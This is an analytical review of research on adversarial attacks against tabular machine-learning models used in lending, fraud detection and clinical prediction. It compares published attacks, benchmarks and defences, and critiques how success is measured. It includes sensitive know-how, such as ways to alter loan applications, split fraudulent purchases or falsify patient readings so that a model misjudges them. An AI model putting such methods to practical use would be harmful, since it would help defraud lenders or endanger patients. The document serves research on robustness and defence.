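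A newer approach trains a generative model to produce the altered records. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post from the same Luxembourg research group, describes adding a layer that repairs the generator's output so that, for example, total income equals salary plus bonus plus other income. Training the generator takes work, but it can then alter a record in a single step.

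### Attacking trees

Gradient attacks don't work directly on decision trees because a tree's output is constant between cutoffs. If a tree tests whether income is below 35,000, raising a false income from 34,000 to 34,500 doesn't change the result of that test.

The same flatness helps a different kind of search, because every value between two cutoffs gives the same result and the attacker only has to try one of them. Imagine a lender that adds up two small trees and refuses any applicant with a total above zero. The first tree gives 0.6 for an income below 35,000, −0.2 from there up to 50,000, and −0.5 from 50,000. The second gives −0.3 for a loan below 11,000 and 0.4 otherwise. Together they can produce only six results:

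| Income | Loan below 11,000 | Loan of 11,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35,000 | 0.3, refuse | 1.0, refuse |
| 35,000 to 49,999 | −0.5, approve | 0.2, refuse |
| 50,000 or more | −0.8, approve | −0.1, approve |

An applicant who earns 34,000 and asks for 12,000 starts at 1.0. They can get approved by claiming an income of 50,000, or by claiming an income of 35,000 and asking for 10,999.

Real models add up hundreds of trees, so nobody can list every combination. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, described an exact search that hands the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. The program also contains three kinds of condition:

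- The tests must agree with each other. If income is below 35,000, it must also be below 50,000.
- Exactly one end point, or leaf, of each tree must be active, and it must match the tests that lead to it.
- The sum of the active leaves must fall on the other side of the decision threshold.

The solver then finds the smallest change that meets all the conditions. It can also enforce rules between columns, such as requiring each applicant to have exactly one housing status. The search can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, for tree ensembles, even determining whether any record gets the opposite decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

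Their faster alternative changes one column per round, each time making the change that moves the total furthest towards the other decision, until the decision flips. For the applicant above, it would pick the income of 50,000 in the first round. The method is fast because it visits each point in a tree at most once per round, but it may miss a smaller change that involves altering two columns together.

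Both methods need the full structure of the trees, so they are white-box attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues tested them on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, where tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool. A credit model may not be as easy to fool, because the columns of a loan record can't vary as freely as pixels.

An attacker who can only submit records and read the scores can search a graph instead. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) treats every possible record as a point and every permitted change as a link with a cost to the attacker. Its best-first search starts at the original record, scores the records one change away, continues from the most promising one, and stops when it finds a record that evades the model. The search works on trees as well as neural networks because it does not need gradients,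 but like MOEVA, it needs a numerical score for every record it tries.

### How large is a change?

The meaning of the budget in the second condition depends on how d is measured. The four usual mathematical distances give different results for the two ways of getting past the toy lender above.

| Distance | Claim an income of 50,000 | Claim 35,000 and borrow 10,999 |
|---|---|---|
| L0: number of columns changed | 1 | 2 |
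| L1: sum of the changes | 16,000 | 2,001 |
| L2: straight-line distance | 16,000 | 1,415 |
| L∞: largest single change | 16,000 | 1,001 |

The first option scores better on L0, and the second scores better on the other three. None of the four reflects that a genuine payslip for 34,000 would contradict both claims, or that requesting a smaller loan involves no false statement.

Rescaling the columns helps to compare money with months, but it can make a change of category too large for the attack to allow. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues scale each column to run from 0 to 1 and, on the Lending Club data, limit the L2 distance between the original and altered records to 0.2. They store a category as several yes-or-no columns, so changing the purpose of a loan turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The distance is √2, or about 1.41, which is seven times the limit. Taken literally,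 the limit rules out lying about the loan's purpose, which is one of the easiest lies to tell on the form and one that lenders rarely check.

Kireev and colleagues argue for measuring change by what it costs the attacker. Their example is a fraudulent transaction of $200 from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether switching to an iPhone is a "small" change, but it has a price. They define the attacker's utility as

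u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

where g is the gain from a successful attack and c is the cost of making the change. The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. Suppose a second phone costs $300 and τ is zero. Using it for a $200 fraud loses $100, so the attacker won't bother, but using it for a $2,000 fraud makes $1,700. A defence that treats both transactions as equally important may protect the wrong one.

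Costs can also differ by direction, which a distance doesn't allow. Overstating income takes a forged payslip, while understating it takes nothing.

The weak point is the cost estimate. Kireev and colleagues say that the defender needs only a lower bound, since a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones. But a safe lower bound can be hard to find. The $300 phone costs only $30 per transaction if the fraudster uses it ten times, and a forged payslip template costs almost nothing after the first use. A bank that prices each record separately could badly overestimate the cost of an attack.

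*CaFA*, by Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, learns rules from the training data instead of asking anyone for prices or rules. The rules are denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never occur together in a pair of rows. For loans, one such rule would be that two rows can't have the same amount, rate and term but different instalments. A program could therefore catch the invalid 8,000 loan by comparing it with other loans of 8,000, without knowing the formula. CaFA tolerates violations in up to 1% of the training data so that a few typing errors don't hide a useful rule.

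The attack then has two more stages. First, a version of PGD alters the record, changing each numerical column by at most one-thirtieth of its range. If stated incomes run from 0 to 150,000, it can change an income by up to 5,000. It rounds whole-number columns and switches a category only to another valid one. To keep the number of changed columns low, it then runs repeatedly, each time freezing the column that contributes least. In the last stage, a solver adjusts as few columns as possible until the record satisfies the learned rules.

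That last stage resembles the earlier attack that combined PGD with a solver and failed. Ben-Tov and colleagues think their attack works better because the altered record breaks fewer rules before the solver starts, so the solver has less to correct.

Learned rules may forbid records that are merely rare, such as a 19-year-old with a large inheritance, so the attack misses false records that would pass. They may also omit a real rule, so the attack counts successes that no applicant could achieve. To save computing time, CaFA compares each column only with the same column in another row, so it can only approximate the rule that open accounts must not exceed total accounts through comparisons with other applicants. The cap on numerical changes is also sensitive to outliers, since one applicant with an income of 3 million would raise the permitted change from 5,000 to 100,000 for everybody.

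### From the transaction to the features

As described so far, all these attacks change the columns that the model reads. A fraudster can't edit most of those columns directly. They choose the amount, time and merchant of a transaction, and the bank's software combines these with the card's history to compute features such as the number of purchases in the last 30 days.

Simonetto and colleagues write this computation as a function φ that maps a raw object z to its features, x = φ(z). An attack on the features produces altered features x′, but it works in reality only if the attacker can create a raw object z′ with φ(z′) = x′.

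Suppose a stolen card has made 19 purchases in the last 30 days, averaging $40, and the fraudster wants to spend $600. One feature is the new amount divided by the earlier average, which is 600/40 = 15. An attacker who alters the features directly might find that the model approves the transaction if this one value falls to 5. But to get that ratio with a real $600 purchase, the fraudster would have to raise the earlier average to $120, for example by making 19 extra purchases of $200 each, for a total of $3,800. Those purchases would double the number of transactions on the card, and the fraud model would score each one.

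Splitting the $600 into three purchases of $200 is much easier. The first has a ratio of 5, and the next two have lower ratios because each purchase raises the average. But this is no longer an attack on one record, since it creates three records and changes the history behind each, so a method that searches for a single x′ near x would not find it.

A fraudster can add purchases to the history but can't delete old ones, so the count can't fall until old purchases drop out of the 30-day window. Labelling this column "mutable" or "immutable" would therefore overstate or understate, respectively, what the attacker can change.

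Some researchers instead alter the raw objects, in what is called a problem-space attack. This method ensures that every altered record could exist, but researchers have to work out the permitted changes separately for each application, so a method for malware doesn't work for card payments. Feature-space attacks are easier to reuse and compare, which helps to explain why much of the research on tables relies on them.

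For loan applications, the gap can make an attack easier. If an applicant enters a false income, the bank's software computes a loan-to-income ratio that matches it. If the applicant changes the loan amount, the software also recalculates the instalment, so they can't submit the invalid record with 8,000 and 332.14. The instalment check can detect when someone edits the database directly and forgets to update the second column, but not when an applicant enters a false income.

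## How often does this succeed when the altered record must be valid?

Published success rates run from 0% to 100%, and differences in test design explain much of that range. An attack that doesn't enforce the rules for a valid record produces almost nothing usable, while one that enforces them during its search can flip thousands of decisions by the same model. Success also depends on whether the model relies on columns that the attacker can change. In two tests on systems that companies were using, the reported success rates were 8.45% and 13.6%.

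### Attacks on two working systems

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a model from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The model decides whether to allow payments that would overdraw an account. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 separately trained decision trees. Each request has 46 columns, and the researchers let the attack change 16 of them. A confidentiality agreement keeps the columns secret.

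The team first tried three standard attacks, none of which produced a valid record. One changes the outcomes of the tests inside each tree until the decision flips, and it succeeded in flipping the decision for 75% of records. The other two follow the gradient of a neural network trained to imitate the forest, and they flipped the decision for 17% and 80%.

These attacks had no information about how the columns relate to each other, so they could, for example, lower a customer's debt-to-income ratio without changing the debt or the income. Ghamizi and colleagues adapted the tree attack to leave immutable columns unchanged and update dependent ones, but it still never produced a valid record that changed the decision. They also tried the exact solver from Kantchelian and colleagues on a public credit dataset with half as many columns, and after 20 hours it had not found a valid record that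 changed the decision either.

CoEvA2, a genetic algorithm and forerunner of MOEVA, scores each candidate record by a weighted sum of four goals: obeying the rules (weight 1,000), producing a large overdraft (100), changing the model's decision (2) and staying close to the original (1). In a test on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected, it found a valid record that the model approved for 17.2% of them, and one with an overdraft above 1,000 currency units for 8.45%. The paper also reports more than 13,000 successful records, but these come from about 340 requests, or roughly 38 per request.

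The bank's procedure would help an attacker, because staff re-examine the requests that the model rejects, and nobody would look at a false request that the model approved until repayment was overdue. Finding such a request is much harder for an outsider, because CoEvA2 needed the model's scores for hundreds of thousands of candidates per request, which took about nine minutes of computing. The successful records also tended toward the largest overdraft the system allows, which might well attract attention.

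Retraining the forest on 4,000 altered records that had fooled it, with their correct labels, stopped the attack completely on 4,000 new requests. However, the test used the same attack with the same settings, and an attacker could change both.

The other working system detects fraud. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony, 2021) reports that standard attack software stopped too early because it assumed a threshold of 0.5. Fraud is so rare that a company might block every transaction scoring above 0.05. If an attack lowers a score from 0.60 to 0.45, the software records a success, but that company would still block the transaction.

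Cartella and colleagues reported that, with the correct threshold, three attacks succeeded on every risky application they tried from the German Credit data. The researchers also added a penalty for altering fields that human investigators often check, which cut such changes by 64% for one attack and 16% for the other two. A fraud system in production missed 13.6% of the altered frauds. The attacker in this test has the training data but doesn't know the model's design. Cartella and colleagues required realistic values and left non-editable fields unchanged, which is a weaker standard than in the BGL test, which enforced rules between columns.

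### Five neural networks on one loan dataset

Neither company could release its data, so other researchers can't repeat these tests. In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy published *TabularBench*, a public benchmark with five datasets covering loans, phishing, botnets, malware and intensive care. They attacked five types of neural network with CAA, which combines gradient and genetic search. They also tested adversarial training, which means training a model on altered records with their correct labels.

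Their results below show accuracy, in per cent, on 1.2 million Lending Club loans, where the attacker wants to turn a refusal into an approval.

| Network | Normal training, before attack | Normal training, after attack | Adversarial training, before attack | Adversarial training, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
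| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The five normally trained networks perform about equally well before the attack, but afterwards four are nearly useless, while STG still gets more than half of its answers right. STG learns to switch off columns it doesn't need, so it may rely on columns that the attacker can't change, but the benchmark didn't test this explanation.

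More computation would not have made the attack much more successful. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100, every network's accuracy on the loan data fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The zeros for TabNet probably measure accuracy only on loans that the model should refuse, since a model that got every loan wrong could be made perfect by reversing its answers, which seems impossible. If so, adversarial training turned TabNet into a model that approves everybody. The same training greatly helped TabTransformer and RLN but made STG far worse, so a bank would have to check its effect on ordinary accuracy before relying on it. In 16 of the 20 pairings of network and dataset that Simonetto and colleagues compared, adding artificial training rows by at least one method made the adversarially trained network more robust.

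They also found that a normally trained network's resistance to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict its resistance to attacks that obey them. A bank that tested its models only with attacks that ignore the rules could therefore choose one that is more vulnerable to valid altered records. They did not attack any tree-based models, although they say XGBoost predicts about as well as these networks.

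### Filter afterwards, or obey the rules throughout?

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the result depends on the way a test handles invalid records. They used a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. Their tests follow three protocols:

- *Protocol A* ignores the rules during the attack and counts every altered record.
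- *Protocol B* takes the same altered records and throws away the invalid ones.
- *Protocol C* repairs the record after every step of the attack. One version, C1, only repairs. The other, C2, also freezes the columns that the attacker can't change.

The table gives the number of valid flips, meaning altered records that satisfy all the rules and change the decision. The attack is CAPGD, run against the neural network, and each figure is the average of three runs.

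| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Filtered afterwards (B) | Repaired during the attack (C1) | Repaired, immutable columns frozen (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online transactions | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card transactions | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD card transactions | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | – | – |

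CCFD has anonymised columns, so nobody can write meaningful rules for it. Zeng and colleagues included it as a control, and as expected, filtering made no difference.

On Lending Club, the gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 comes mostly from the instalment formula. An attack that ignores the formula changes the loan amount, interest rate and instalment separately, so the three values almost never satisfy it. For example, the 10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If one step lowers the amount to 9,900 and the instalment to 331, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be 328.82. Protocol B discards the record, even if the model would have approved the corrected version. Protocol C replaces 331 with 328.82 and continues the search from there.

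The network was about equally easy to fool in each case. Dividing the valid flips by the share of flips that were valid gives roughly 2,830 flips for both C1 and C2, and the rounded figures for Protocol A are consistent with a similar total. The number of flips that satisfied the rules did change. Someone who saw only the 3.7 figure might conclude that the model was safe, but the figure was low because the attack was bad at producing valid loans.

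Freezing columns raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. The repair probably fixed only the instalment, so the attack could still break other rules, for example by raising open accounts above total accounts. Freezing those columns keeps them at their original, valid values.

Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about 26,800 loans. If they attacked all of them, the 2,832.3 flipped decisions are about 11% of the total. Flips in either direction count, so the figure can include good borrowers who were refused because their records were altered, a result no applicant would want.

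On IEEE-CIS, freezing columns had the opposite effect and cut the valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3. The researchers conclude that the fraud model gets most of its information from columns outside the attacker's control, whereas the loan model depends heavily on what applicants provide. If so, a bank could make evasion harder by choosing different columns, without changing the type of model. But the result depends on which columns are frozen. A fraudster can't edit an internal risk score directly, but might change it by buying a few cheap items first.

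### Which models and defences did better?

Zeng and colleagues mostly report PR-AUC, which is higher when a model catches more of the rare positive cases with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of positives, which is 0.20 in the loan data. The neural network scored 0.308 on unaltered loans and 0.105 under attack, which is worse than guessing because the attack made it rank many good borrowers as riskier than bad ones.

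To compare the network with trees, the researchers used Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the model's scores. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first under Protocol A with 0.109 and XGBoost ranked last with 0.037. Under Protocol B the order reversed, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the network at 0.432. On Lending Club, XGBoost ranked first under Protocol A and the ensemble ranked first under Protocol B. XGBoost ranked first under both protocols on the other two datasets.

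The reversal on IEEE-CIS is weaker evidence for XGBoost than it looks. The neural network's 0.432 after filtering is almost identical to its 0.433 with no attack, so the ranking under Protocol B seems to depend mainly on how well the models predict on ordinary data.

XGBoost's lead on CCFD is fragile too. It scored 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, not its output probabilities. Unless HopSkipJump made much larger changes to the records, XGBoost scored well under Square Attack only because that attack was weak. Each CCFD test set has about ten frauds, so any score on that data is very noisy.

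The bigger gap is that Zeng and colleagues give no Protocol C result for XGBoost alone. They give one only for the ensemble that includes it, which did far worse under C2 than the neural network on IEEE-CIS (0.030 against 0.412) and Sparkov (0.093 against 0.501). A purely tree-based model facing an attacker whose altered records must be valid is the case closest to most banks' situation, and the best evidence on it is still the result for the BGL forest from 2020.

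They tested two defences on the neural network, using Protocol C2 where rules existed and Protocol A on CCFD. The figures are PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules. On the loan data, the adversarially trained network scored as well under attack as the undefended network did without one. As in the BGL study, the researchers used the same kind of attack for training and testing.

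Clipping, which pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit, either didn't help or did harm, because the attack could move a number by at most 0.1 standard deviations. If incomes average 75,000 with a standard deviation of 40,000, a false income can differ from the true one by at most 4,000, but clipping changes only incomes above 195,000. It leaves nearly all the false values unchanged and distorts genuine extremes, which may be some of the best signs of fraud.

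### Two attempts to put a price on it

In two papers from December 2025, the independent researcher Baviskar tried to measure the financial damage. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports an attack on a neural network, using a credit dataset that the paper doesn't name. The attack lowered AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%.

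That 5% is a rise in calculated expected loss, not money a bank would lose. The paper multiplies each borrower's predicted chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it that the bank wouldn't recover. Suppose a borrower owes 10,000, the bank would lose half of it in a default, and the true chance of default is 30%. The expected loss is 1,500. If the borrower lies and the model predicts 15%, the calculated loss falls to 750, although the bank's real risk hasn't changed. Successful lies lower this measure, but it rose in the experiment because the attack altered every borrower's record and made good borrowers look riskier.

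In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested whether attacks do more harm in turbulent markets. The study split Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, and trained a separate LightGBM model on each group. The attack lowered AUC by 0.0446 for the calm period and by 0.0877 for the turbulent one, 1.97 times as much.

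This result is doubtful because both models had a perfect AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, which is not credible for predicting which borrowers will default. The paper attributes the perfect score to how clearly the chosen columns separate the two groups. A likelier cause is leakage, meaning that the data include something the lender learns only later, such as how much the borrower has repaid. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data have this fault.

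The attack estimates the slope of a tree-based model by changing each column by 0.0001, but a tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so most of those estimates should be zero. The paper's loss figures also don't support its claim about turbulent markets, because expected loss rose more in the calm period (212.5%) than in the turbulent one (197.8%).

### From a flipped record to a successful fraud

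None of these experiments tested the altered records with payslip checks, phone calls or a loan officer's review. If an attack gets a model to approve 100 applications by changing stated income, and document checks catch 90 of the false incomes, only 10 frauds succeed. The same checks would not catch a false loan purpose. The published success rates don't separate changes that such checks can catch from changes they can't, so no single reduction would convert them into real-world rates.

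These figures could also be too low. Someone willing to forge a payslip can add 40,000 to their income as easily as 4,000, so a limit of 0.1 standard deviations makes less sense for income than for an image, where a larger change might be visible. The limits in *FraudBench* and *TabularBench* also appear too tight to allow a change of category, such as a false loan purpose.

Researchers use their own judgement to decide which columns an attack may change. Zeng and colleagues let the borrower change the loan amount, so some of the 2,832.3 flips may be honest requests for a smaller loan.

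The Lending Club data contain only loans that the platform approved, so a "refusal" in these benchmarks is a model's prediction about someone who got a loan. The data leave out rejected applicants, who have the most reason to lie.

A success rate gives every record the same weight, regardless of the money involved. Suppose one attack gets 10 of 100 frauds past a model, each worth 50, and another gets 2 of 100 past it, each worth 5,000. The first has five times the success rate, but it costs the bank 500, while the second costs it 10,000. BGL's minimum overdraft of 1,000 partly accounted for the amounts involved, and it cut the attack's success rate from 17.2% to 8.45%.

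## Can a clinical prediction be changed by editing the patient's record?

Editing a patient's record can change a clinical prediction, at least in experiments. In one of the earliest, changing about 3% of the numbers in an intensive-care record reversed a model's prediction for more than half of the patients predicted to survive. It is much less clear whether a doctor would believe the altered records. Researchers have mostly judged plausibility with software or a permitted range of values, and hardly any seem to have asked a clinician.

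### How a clinical row differs from a loan application

Unlike a loan form, which an applicant fills in once, a patient's hospital record contains repeated measurements. An intensive-care model may use 48 hourly values of each measurement, so a false value can be inconsistent with those before and after it. The record lists diagnoses and drugs as codes grouped by visit, and an attacker can only add, remove or replace these codes.

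Physiology links many of the columns. The acidity of blood (pH), for example, depends on bicarbonate and on PaCO₂, the pressure of carbon dioxide in the arteries:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂))

A bicarbonate of 24 and a PaCO₂ of 40 give a pH of 7.40. If someone changes only the PaCO₂, to 50, the pH should be 7.30, so the recorded 7.40 is inconsistent with the other two values, just as a wrong instalment is inconsistent with the other terms of a loan. The clinical rule is looser than the loan rule because the three values may come from samples taken hours apart.

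Clinical records also have many gaps. Suppose a monitor records the heart rate every hour, but the laboratory measures potassium only twice in four hours:

| | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 112 | 115 | 109 | 118 |
| Potassium, as measured | 3.3 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Potassium, as the model reads it | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Software has filled the gaps in the potassium readings with the patient's average. An experiment on the model's input can change the 07:00 value alone, even though no test produced it. Someone editing the hospital's database would have to invent a test or alter a real one. Changing the 09:00 result to 3.9 would also raise both filled values to 3.6. The gaps also carry information, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues,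 2022) used a pattern of missing values as a backdoor trigger.

### The first attacks on health records

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. They prepared 37,559 records, each with 912 entries covering 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours. Their model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.909.

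The attack looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

max(Z_now(x′) − Z_target(x′), 0) + λ × Σ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Z_now is the network's raw output for its current prediction, and Z_target is its raw output for the opposite one. The first term falls to zero once the prediction flips. The second term penalizes every change to the record, with weight λ. In each round the program follows the gradient, then cancels any change smaller than λ, which leaves most of the record untouched. A higher λ produces fewer but larger changes, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one that best balanced the number and size of changes for each patient.

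The attack changed the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. It did so by altering about 3% of the entries (roughly 27 of 912), with no change exceeding 15% of that measurement's range. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder, which is somewhat reassuring because missing a dying patient is the more dangerous error. The model already raised many false alarms before the attack, as only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did so.

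A year later, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, attacked sequences of medical codes rather than measurements. Their method, LAVA, looks for the codes that most influence the prediction and tries to change as few of them as possible without attracting attention. It cut the PR-AUC of the targeted models from 0.5 to 0.08.

Unlike LAVA, which needs the model's gradients, the attack in *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) needs only the model's score. It estimates how much each visit and code contributes by comparing the score with and without it. It then picks codes to attack, tries up to ten replacements for each from the same diagnostic category, and keeps the one that changes the score most. Over repeated attempts, it learns which positions are worth attacking.

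The attack was tested on insurance claims for three diseases, with about 40 visits per patient and four or five codes per visit. It had access to 20 visits and could change five codes, about 3% of an average record. The table gives its success rates in per cent against three neural networks, and those of LAVA, rerun in the same study, against one of them.

| Disease | MedAttacker on HiTANet | MedAttacker on SAnD | MedAttacker on RETAIN | LAVA on RETAIN |
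|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Kidney disease | 21.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Dementia | 26.8 | 4.4 | 14.7 | 11.4 |

These rates are much lower than in the intensive-care experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Ye and colleagues divided the successes by all test patients, including those the model had already got wrong, and allowed only replacements within a category. Loosening the limits raised the success rate against HiTANet on heart failure to 30.5% with 15 changes, and to 31.3% with five changes but access to 40 visits.

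In Ye and colleagues' results on kidney disease, the attack succeeded more often against SAnD, a transformer, than against RETAIN, a recurrent model. They nevertheless recommend transformers as the more robust choice.

### Reversing a hospital's priorities

A hospital may care more about which patient will become ill first than about a yes-or-no prediction. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four models that predict the time until acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients with an average of 66 medical codes each, and the attack altered the records of 3,549 of them.

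The c-index measures ranking as the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5, as with AUC. Under attack, the c-index of one of the models, DeepSurv, fell from 0.693 to 0.057, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Random edits lowered the c-index only to 0.564.

This is more a stress test than a forecast of what an attacker could do. The program edited every patient's record and used the patients' real outcomes to decide whose predicted time to lengthen and whose to shorten. An attacker who wanted one patient treated sooner would need far fewer edits.

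### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little recent evidence. Some of the most relevant work comes from one Canadian group, and there seems to be no comparable recent experiment on hospital readmission.

*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts future blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor sends a reading to a phone about every five minutes, and an app uses the model's predictions to recommend an insulin dose for the patient to approve. A hypothetical attacker intercepts the readings and raises them so that the app recommends too much insulin. The data came from 12 patients over eight weeks.

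In one half of the group, the attack changed as many as 100% of a patient's normal glucose predictions to high ones before meals, and as many as 97.9% after them. For the most resistant patients, the figures were 67.4% and 44.2%. However, the attack replaced normal readings with ones that were already high, from 125 to 499 mg/dL before meals and from 180 to 499 mg/dL after them. A model that receives high readings and predicts that glucose will stay high is working correctly. The experiment therefore shows the danger of an unprotected sensor more than a weakness specific to the model.

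In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) extended the work to a sepsis model and an intensive-care mortality model, altering one vital sign in each. They focused mainly on anomaly detectors, which flag readings unlike the genuine ones they were trained on. Training the detectors on patients whose data the attack affected less, and adding some altered readings, raised the share of attacks caught by an average of 16.2% in the black-box tests.

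In the diabetes data, a standard detector missed more false readings from a patient whose real glucose was often abnormal, because a false high value looked like that patient's usual readings. Checks of this kind may therefore give the sickest patients the least protection.

The detectors trained only on genuine data would also be hard to use in practice, because their threshold flags about half of the readings they learned from. With a reading every five minutes, a similar rate in use would mean about 144 false alarms a day. The simulated attacker also did not try to avoid detection, and one who did could escape it more often.

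### Would a clinician believe the record?

A small change to a model's input can be large enough to change a diagnosis. Suppose the potassium values in a dataset run from 2.5 to 5.5 mmol/L. A change of 15% of that range is 0.45 mmol/L, enough to raise a low value of 3.3 to a normal 3.75. A doctor who trusted the false value might not treat the deficiency, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. An attacker who can make this edit can therefore harm the patient by misleading the doctor, even if the hospital doesn't use a model.

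Sun and colleagues did not strictly limit their attack to plausible changes, and it could alter bicarbonate, PaCO₂ and pH independently. It also favoured recent entries, where a false value is harder to spot at first because no later test contradicts it, though the next blood sample might expose it. In one example, a higher sodium value several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards "survives", while a higher value at the final hour pushed it towards "dies". An attack that exploited both effects would make sodium rise and then suddenly drop, and a doctor who saw that would probably repeat the test.

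Limiting readings to a plausible range doesn't rule out false ones. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues describe pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute as plausible, although the highest rate in their data was 130. An alarm for rates above 130 would catch all of them. In the glucose experiments, the limits apply to each reading but not to the change from the previous one, so a rise from 90 to 210 in five minutes would count as valid. Repeating the measurement helps only if the second reading comes from a different source, such as a finger-prick test, because the attacker could also falsify another reading from the same sensor.

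Attacks that edit medical codes have more sophisticated rules. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues point out that type 1 and type 2 diabetes are next to each other in the classification but almost never occur together, and that a fracture can't be both open and closed. They therefore allowed a replacement or added code only if it often appeared alongside the original, and they used a neural network to check that the patient's whole history remained similar.

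Yet the attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, doing so in 12.4% of attacks. The added code passes the rules because patients with related heart disease often have it too. A cardiologist would expect the record to also show blood tests, an electrocardiogram and treatment, and might well ask the patient about it.

The worked example from Ye and colleagues is easier to believe. Three replacements in a patient's record lowered the predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One changed lower back pain to a neck complaint, and another chronic airway obstruction to a form of chronic bronchitis. The last changed alcohol abuse at the second visit to alcohol dependence in remission, although the third and fourth visits still listed alcohol abuse. A careful reader could notice this conflict, but might attribute it to a relapse or careless coding.

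In their review of tabular attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues say a study considers plausibility only if it both discusses and evaluates it, through automated checks or human review. The code-based studies meet that standard better than the early work on vital signs, but an automated score can't show how often an altered record would fool a clinician. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by mixing altered and genuine records, giving them to doctors who don't know which are which, and counting how many they question.

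### Using an attack to find fragile measurements

Sun and colleagues wanted to help hospitals find the measurements where an error matters most. They scored each measurement at each hour by multiplying the largest change the attack made to that entry in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed the entry. For example, if the largest change was 0.2 and the attack altered the entry in 10% of patients, the score was 0.02. They then added each measurement's scores over the 48 hours.

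Sodium ranked first for flipping a prediction from "survives" to "dies", with a score of 0.64, followed by PaCO₂ and bicarbonate. For flipping "dies" to "survives", creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ranked first with 1.95, ahead of sodium with 1.48. Lactate ranked third for this second flip but only sixteenth of 19 for the first. Which measurement is most fragile therefore depends on which error a hospital is more worried about.

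A high score doesn't prove that a model relies too heavily on a measurement. Creatinine does help to predict death, and a model that ignored it would probably be worse. The direction of the effect can be more revealing. For one of Sun and colleagues' patients, lowering creatinine helped to push the prediction from "survives" to "dies", although high creatinine is the usual sign of failing kidneys. Muscle loss, which lowers creatinine, might explain this, but developers should investigate such results before they use a model.

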